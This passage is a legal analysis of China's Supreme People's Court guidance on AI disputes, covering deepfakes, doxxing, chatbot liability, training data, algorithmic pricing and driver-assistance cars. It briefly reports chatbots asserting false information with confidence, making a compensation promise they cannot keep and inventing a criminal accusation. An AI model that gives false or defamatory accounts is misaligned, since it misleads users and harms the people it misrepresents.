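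Under the rule, it is no defence that everything the doxxer looked at was already public. A photograph of a balcony, a running route and a complaint about a noisy school may each be harmless, but an AI system can combine them to work out a home address. Article 5 treats obtaining the address as the wrong, so the victim does not have to wait for the doxxer to post it. The victim must still show that the doxxer meant to pry, which may be hard if the doxxer claims to have been checking a business contact.

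The June 2025 batch contains a doxxing case that did not depend on AI. Meng and Gao used fan accounts to publish Chen's personal information and incite others to abuse him. The court treated this as an attack on his reputation and ordered them to delete the material, apologise and pay compensation. Article 5 would let a victim in Chen's position claim a breach of privacy instead, at least where AI was involved, without proving damage to reputation. The article also makes it an infringement to use AI to film, spy on or listen in to someone's private spaces and activities, unless a law allows it or the person has clearly agreed.

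### Injunctions under Article 8

A claim for damages usually comes too late to help the victim of a deepfake. Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's research office, gave the reasons when the SPC presented the AI Opinions: fakes are cheap to make, spread fast, reach many people and do harm that is hard to reverse. People's Court Daily, in its account of the judicial committee's meeting, adds that victims struggle to gather evidence, often have nowhere to complain and face high legal costs. Yin's case has a 2023 case number and ended in April 2024. Someone whose face is in a sexual video cannot wait that long for a ruling, though a voice actor perhaps can.

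Article 8 tells courts how to use the injunction in Article 997 of the Civil Code. The applicant must have evidence that someone is violating their personality rights or is about to, and that the harm will be irreparable unless the court acts promptly. In Si's example, if a victim can prove that someone has used AI face-swapping to spread a sexual rumour about her, the court can order that person to stop. It can also order the platform and the AI service provider to take measures to keep the harm from spreading.

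The power over platforms and AI companies is probably the most useful part for victims. Article 997 itself provides only for ordering the wrongdoer to stop, and the wrongdoer may be an anonymous account. A platform can be identified and located, and it can remove every copy it hosts.

Shen pointed out that Article 8 also limits the court. The measures must fit the circumstances and go no further than necessary, which leaves platforms some discretion. A court would thus find it easier to justify an order to take down one video than an order to disable a face-swapping tool for everyone.

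SPC vice-president He Xiaorong had already said in September 2025 that the court would step up the use of these injunctions against online violence and false accusations, according to MLex's *China's top court to step up injunction enforcement to protect personality rights* (2025). Whether they work against deepfakes will depend on how quickly courts issue them, but Article 997 sets no deadline for the court's decision.

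### Fake celebrity endorsements

When a seller uses an AI copy of a celebrity to promote goods, both the celebrity and the buyers have a grievance. The celebrity can sue under Article 4. In one of the six Beijing cases without SPC backing, Li, a well-known educator, found an online shop using videos of his lectures and a synthetic copy of his voice to sell family-education books. A livestreamer had published the promotional video on commission. The court held the shop's owner jointly liable with the streamer because the owner could have reviewed the video, should have foreseen the risk and did not check whether Li had agreed. It ordered an apology and compensation for Li's losses and legal expenses.

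The AI Opinions also direct courts to support consumers' claims for punitive damages when the imitation amounts to fraud. Zhou Jiahai, head of the SPC's research office, justified this by saying that the law cannot expect every consumer to see through a fake. People's Court Daily words the rule a little more weakly, saying that courts may support such claims.

The amounts come from Article 55 of the Consumer Protection Law, which lets a defrauded buyer claim three times the price, or 500 yuan if that is more, on top of ordinary compensation. Someone who paid 40 yuan for a parenting book could claim 500, which is enough to make a small claim worth bringing, and a seller with thousands of buyers would owe a large sum. But a buyer has to prove fraud, and a seller would probably argue that the buyer wanted the book anyway. A shop might also blame the streamer. The Beijing court rejected a similar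 excuse when Li sued, but his claim concerned personality rights, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the shop itself defrauded its customers.

### Criminal liability

The AI Opinions mainly cover civil disputes. Article 20, their separate article on crime, was not in the draft that went to the judicial committee, although that draft's basic principles already included punishing deliberate AI crime severely. The committee wanted the court to state its position more openly, so the drafters added the article, which states that people who use AI to commit crimes will face criminal liability. The example in People's Court Daily involves driver assistance rather than deepfakes. A driver switches the system on, fits a device that defeats the car's monitoring, and causes an accident.

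Article 20 creates no new offence, because a policy document cannot do so. The basic principles of the AI Opinions also require courts to treat conduct as a crime only if the law makes it one. Zhao lists fraud, defamation and the unlawful acquisition or use of personal information among the AI-enabled conduct the document addresses. All three are already offences under the Criminal Law. A man who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her father commits ordinary fraud, and his sentence depends heavily on how much he took.

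Defamation is harder for victims to pursue. The Criminal Law normally leaves prosecution to the victim unless the defamation seriously harms public order or the national interest, so the victim of a deepfake may first have to find out who made it. Before the AI Opinions, the SPC had given courts one specific instruction on sentencing. In September 2023, in guiding opinions on online violence issued with prosecutors and police, it told courts to punish offenders more heavily for publishing illegal content made with deep-synthesis AI.

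The criminal case in the SPC's June 2025 batch concerns facial data, which is used to make many deepfakes. Xu and Li bought and sold more than 130 sets of personal data that included facial information. The court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information and sentenced them to prison terms and fines. Because their crime was trading the data, the case gives judges little guidance on sentencing someone who uses a face or voice to deceive.

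The police describe impersonation as one of the main forms of AI crime. At a press conference on 24 July 2026, Jiang Guoli (姜国利), head of criminal investigation at the Ministry of Public Security, said offenders pose as acquaintances or authority figures to win a victim's trust. In the first half of 2026, the police handled more than 170 cases of online rumours made with AI and took action against more than 190 people. These figures cover only rumours and count police cases rather than convictions, so they do not measure how often fraud using a cloned voice or face reaches the courts.

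## Who is liable when an AI system or algorithm causes harm

Liability is harder to decide when nobody meant any harm, as when a chatbot falsely reports that someone has a criminal record or a driver-assistance system fails to brake, than when someone clones a voice to deceive. For most cases of unintended harm, the AI Opinions direct courts to ask who was at fault.

### How the SPC wrote the AI Opinions

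The SPC set up a drafting group in 2025. According to People's Court Daily, the group reviewed the AI questions that judges asked most often on the Court Answers Platform, the rules in relevant cases from the People's Court Case Database, and foreign legislation and judgments. It then consulted local courts, the AI industry, scholars and government departments. Susan Finder notes on Supreme People's Court Monitor that it did not consult the general public.

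Finder writes that the SPC's Research Office led the work because the issues went beyond intellectual property, and that the Third Civil Division made a major contribution. She infers who led the group from who was at the press conference and whose names are on the drafters' commentary. She thinks it likely that the SPC consulted the Party's publicity department and the internet regulator, among others, and surmises that it also consulted the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission. She also surmises that the SPC timed the release to fit Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, where AI regulation was on the agenda, though no official commentary gives that reason.

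Finder also thinks the SPC chose a policy document over a slower judicial interpretation because it intends its interpretations to stay in place for a long time.

While the group was still drafting, the SPC's leaders signalled that they would be lenient about honest mistakes. *China's top court says it treats AI cases with care* (Dang, 2026) reported that SPC President Zhang Jun told the national legislature in March 2026 that courts had correctly judged the "margin for error" in technological innovation. That same week, *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (MLex, 2026) reported that Li Jian favoured a cautious approach in which the SPC would publish representative cases and draw rules from individual rulings.

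The judicial committee, which went through the draft clause by clause, wanted judges to curb the profit motive of AI developers and providers and to make them take more responsibility for safety. But Shen Weixing, the Tsinghua scholar, told the state broadcaster in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the biggest argument during drafting was over the fear that new rules would hold back the technology and the industry.

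### Fault as the default

Under Article 3, a judge first checks whether a statute sets a special standard of liability for the harm. Zhao explains that Chinese law has two such standards: presumed fault, where the defendant has to show that it was not at fault, and no-fault liability, where the defendant is liable even if it was careful. If neither applies, the judge applies Article 1165 of the Civil Code, under which the claimant generally has to prove fault.

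The exceptions are broad. Article 3 refers judges to the Personal Information Protection Law, under which a company that mishandles personal information is presumed to be at fault and must pay for the harm unless it proves otherwise. It also refers them to the Product Quality Law, which makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable even if it was not at fault. Someone injured by a robot mower therefore needs to prove that the mower was defective, but not that its manufacturer was careless. Someone harmed by a chatbot's bad advice about treating a wound will probably have to prove carelessness.

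That difference follows Sun Haoliang's (孙昊亮, 2026) reading in *规则转译*. Sun, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, treats AI in a physical object, such as a self-driving car, as a product. Generative AI mainly produces information and doesn't directly injure anyone, so in his view fault liability normally applies. A high-risk use in medicine or finance raises the standard of care but doesn't change the burden of proof. The two categories will be harder to separate when a chatbot is part of the object, such as when a car's voice assistant tells the driver to ignore a warning light.

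To judge fault, the court considers the setting in which the AI was used, how autonomous and transparent the technology was, and how serious and widespread the risks were. It also considers what the developer or provider did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. A user's fault depends on how far they could foresee and control the harm. The basic principles of the AI Opinions add that courts should distinguish general-purpose models from specialised ones, and open models from closed ones.

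Article 3 does not rank these factors, and some can count both for and against holding the same party liable. A highly autonomous system leaves its user with less control, which is a reason to hold the developer liable, but it also makes any particular mistake harder for the developer to foresee. In *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”*, Fang Jianzhong (方建中, 2026), a professor in Hangzhou, welcomes the AI Opinions overall but thinks the standard for finding fault is still not workable enough. The criticism is reasonable, because a trial judge can use the list to structure a judgment but not to determine how much testing was enough.

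### When a chatbot invents something

Article 7 deals with generative AI that harms someone's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. It adapts the notice rule in Article 1195 of the Civil Code, which lawmakers wrote for platforms that host user uploads. The person harmed notifies the provider, and the notice must contain the sender's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. If the provider does not then promptly take steps such as stopping the system from generating the content, it is liable for the harm.

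A notice to a platform normally has to identify the offending page. Sun points out that a chatbot's answer has no web address, because it doesn't exist until somebody asks the question, so Article 7 drops that requirement. A platform can remedy the harm by deleting a post, but a chatbot's provider has to keep its model from repeating the false statement, perhaps in other words. The easiest way is to block every answer that contains the person's name, which would also suppress accurate information.

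*China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that Si Yanli of the SPC's research office defended the rule on the grounds that providers can hardly foresee what users will type and cannot review every output. The drafters also consider harm from generative AI very similar to older kinds of online infringement. The comparison is weaker when a chatbot invents a defamatory story unprompted, because the provider's own system generates the libel, whereas a platform only hosts what a user posts. The person defamed may also never learn of the story, since each answer appears only on the screen of the user who asked.

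People's Court Daily mentions two cases about AI "hallucinations", the usual term for false statements that an AI system presents confidently. The provider won the better-known case. In June 2025 a user called Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave inaccurate information about one of the campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. It withdrew the statement only after Liang pasted in admissions information from the university's website, and it then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the provider for 9,999 yuan.

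The court held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make a binding promise, either for itself or as the company's messenger, agent or representative, so the 100,000 yuan offer was not binding on anyone. The company also argued that it had taken proper care and that Liang had lost nothing. Zhang Jun's March 2026 work report almost certainly refers to this case. According to Dang, the report cited an unnamed ruling that a generative AI service's error was not an infringement, because the developer had exercised due diligence and had not actually harmed the plaintiff's rights. The SPC thus approved the ruling's reasoning in its most prominent annual document.

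In the other case, an AI system made up a criminal accusation and the court held the provider liable. The newspaper doesn't name the court or give the facts, so it is unclear whether the provider lost because it ignored a complaint or because it had been careless before anyone complained. Article 7 leaves the same uncertainty, because it makes a provider liable for ignoring a notice but doesn't expressly rule out liability before one arrives, and Article 3 still requires reasonable care. The two outcomes are easy to reconcile. Liang could check the answer and had suffered no loss. Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal may never have used the service, so an on-screen warning that answers may be wrong doesn't protect them.

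It is also uncertain how much of the harm a provider is liable for. Under Article 1195, a platform that ignores a notice shares liability only for the additional harm that follows. For content that an AI system generates on its own, Article 7 refers only to "the harm caused". Claimants will argue that this includes harm done before the notice, while providers will argue that Article 1195's limit still applies.

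Users who deliberately get a chatbot to defame someone are liable. If a student designs prompts to make a chatbot write that a teacher takes bribes, the teacher can sue the student. She can also notify the provider, which must stop generating the content and block the prompts that produce it. If the provider doesn't do so promptly, she can sue both the student and the provider.

Article 1197 of the Civil Code makes an online service jointly liable, even without a notice, if it knew or should have known that a user was using the service to infringe someone's rights and did nothing. Lawyers call this the red-flag rule because the infringement is conspicuous. The AI Opinions have no article on it, but the judicial committee said that courts may apply Article 1197 to AI providers, and members of the drafting group addressed the point in their published commentary. An app whose most popular template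 turns photographs of real women into nude images would be an obvious candidate. The rule fits hallucinations less well because it concerns infringement by users.

### Personal information in training data

Article 6 gives AI developers more freedom to use personal information than the Opinions give them to use copyrighted works. The SPC has left open the question of training on copyrighted works. A developer may generally train a model on personal information that people have made public themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public, if the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. If training would significantly affect someone's rights, the developer must obtain that person's consent as the law requires.

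The rule comes from Article 27 of the Personal Information Protection Law, and judges had struggled to interpret "reasonable". Under the SPC's text, they should consider whether the processing was necessary and appropriate for what the model does, how sensitive the information is and how its use might affect the person, and what uses the person could reasonably have expected when making it public. For example, a restaurant owner who puts her work number on a website expects strangers to read it. But if a father describes his son's epilepsy in a parents' forum to get help from other parents, a court could well find that training a commercial model on his post goes beyond what he expected.

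One member of the judicial committee wanted clearer working rules so that companies and courts would handle personal information more carefully. Article 6 makes the question more concrete, but it still relies on people to object when they usually don't know that a developer has collected their posts. The article also doesn't explain what happens if they object after training has finished, when removing a post's influence from the model is harder than deleting the post from a dataset.

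### Prices set by algorithm

Chinese consumers call the use of data to overcharge regular customers 大数据杀熟. Under the AI Opinions, a business is liable if it causes harm by using an algorithm to impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms for the same product or service. The wording closely follows Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which already forbids such treatment in automated decisions based on personal information. According to Fang, the internet regulator had also tried to stop the practice from 2022 through its rules on recommendation algorithms.

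A customer mainly gains a clear instruction to the judge. She still has to show that the product was the same, which is difficult for a hotel room or a taxi ride whose price changes by the minute. Even if she has screenshots from two phones, the company can reply that the lower price was a discount for new customers, and the case then depends on whether that difference was reasonable. If the price drew on her personal information, she can argue that the company must prove it was not at fault. But her loss may be only a few yuan, and the punitive damages that the Opinions mention are for fake celebrity endorsements that amount to fraud.

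*科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of 46 technology cases, covers differential treatment by platform algorithms. A Beijing municipal office compiled it with help from the city's high court and other bodies, but it doesn't carry the SPC's endorsement.

### Products and cars

For physical products, liability depends on whether the product was defective rather than on how its maker behaved. Sun reports that, in deciding whether an AI product was defective, judges should consider its nature and purpose, its capacity to learn by itself and how much control the user had. Dai, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, describe a case in which the Taizhou Intermediate People's Court in Jiangsu had already taken a similar approach to an automatic emergency braking system that could not detect certain targets in some situations. The manual clearly warned of this, so the court found no unreasonable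 danger and no defect. Such a warning protects a carmaker less if its advertisements promise that the car drives itself, because the AI Opinions let consumers sue over false or misleading claims about a car's automation.

Courts first apply ordinary traffic accident law to decide which side is responsible for a crash, then look at whether a driver's conduct or a defect in the car caused it. Yicai, drawing on the drafters' commentary, reports that a victim can sue the driver and the maker or seller together if the driver's fault and a defect in a car with driver assistance both contributed to the crash. Each pays according to its share of the blame, or equally if the court can't determine the shares. The drafters argue that this helps victims when the driver has no money and the insurance falls short. But the maker or seller pays only its own share, so a victim may still go without most of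 the compensation if a driver with no money was 80% to blame.

Criminal law is stricter on drivers. Guiding case no. 271, which the SPC released in February 2026, concerns a man who drove drunk in September 2025 with a device that defeats the car's safety monitoring. He slept in the passenger seat while the car travelled for 20 minutes. The court sentenced him to a month and a half of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan for dangerous driving. Caixin's *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026) reports the principle that drivers remain legally liable even when they leave the driver's seat.

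The AI Opinions don't extend the shared-liability rule to fully self-driving cars. Zhang Li (张力), a law dean in Beijing, told Yicai that this is mainly because such cars have no driver, though he thinks the people inside might still have some duty to supervise. A draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law, submitted to the national legislature in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer of such cars responsible for traffic violations committed while the self-driving function is on.

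### Can victims prove fault?

The main objection to fault liability is that the defendant holds the evidence of fault. Suppose a health chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose and she falls ill. To show that the company was careless, she needs to know how it tested the model, whether other users had reported the same mistake, and which safeguards it left out. Sun acknowledges this problem, writing that victims could not enforce their rights in practice if courts kept strictly to the traditional rules of proof.

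The SPC argues that heavy liability at an early stage would dampen the industry's willingness to innovate, People's Daily reports. This argument is more convincing for start-ups than for the largest developers, in an industry whose core was worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to People's Court Daily. But the court had little choice, because the Civil Code allows presumed or no-fault liability only where a statute provides for it, and a policy document cannot create new exceptions. Critics who want AI companies to bear the burden of proof generally need to persuade the legislature.

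The SPC was able to make evidence easier to get. If a party cannot collect evidence for objective reasons, the court can investigate or order that the evidence be preserved. If a company controls the relevant electronic data and refuses without good reason to hand it over, the court can presume that the other side's claim about the data is true. Article 17, which the drafters strengthened during the judicial committee's review, requires judges to explain to the parties what they need to prove and to call on technical experts where necessary.

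These powers should help most after a car crash. The court can require a maker, seller or operator to produce complete and authentic records from the driving system, which may show whether the system was on, what it detected and when it handed control back. Ji Xuehong (纪雪洪), who heads a car-industry research centre in Beijing, argued before the AI Opinions came out that the better-informed side should carry more of the burden of proof. In 每日经济新闻's *“临危甩锅”成历史！* (2026), he adds that the data can also protect a carmaker by proving that the driver failed to take over in time.

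Chatbot cases are harder because even a company's complete records may not show why the model gave a particular answer. The judge then has to decide whether the company's testing and safeguards were good enough, with only Article 3's unranked factors as a guide. Even proving what the chatbot said can be difficult. Sun explains that when AI output is offered as evidence, judges should consider how the prompt shaped the answer and whether repeated tests give consistent results. A hallucination may not recur, so a victim who relies on one screenshot has a weaker case than one who saved several conversations.

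Article 7 also lacks Article 12's requirement that developers in copyright cases produce evidence about their models. A cartoonist whose drawings a model has copied therefore gets more explicit help with proof than a nurse falsely described as a thief in a model's output. The nurse might do better to sue over her personal information as well as her reputation, because if the court accepts that the company mishandled information about her, the company will have to prove that it was not at fault.
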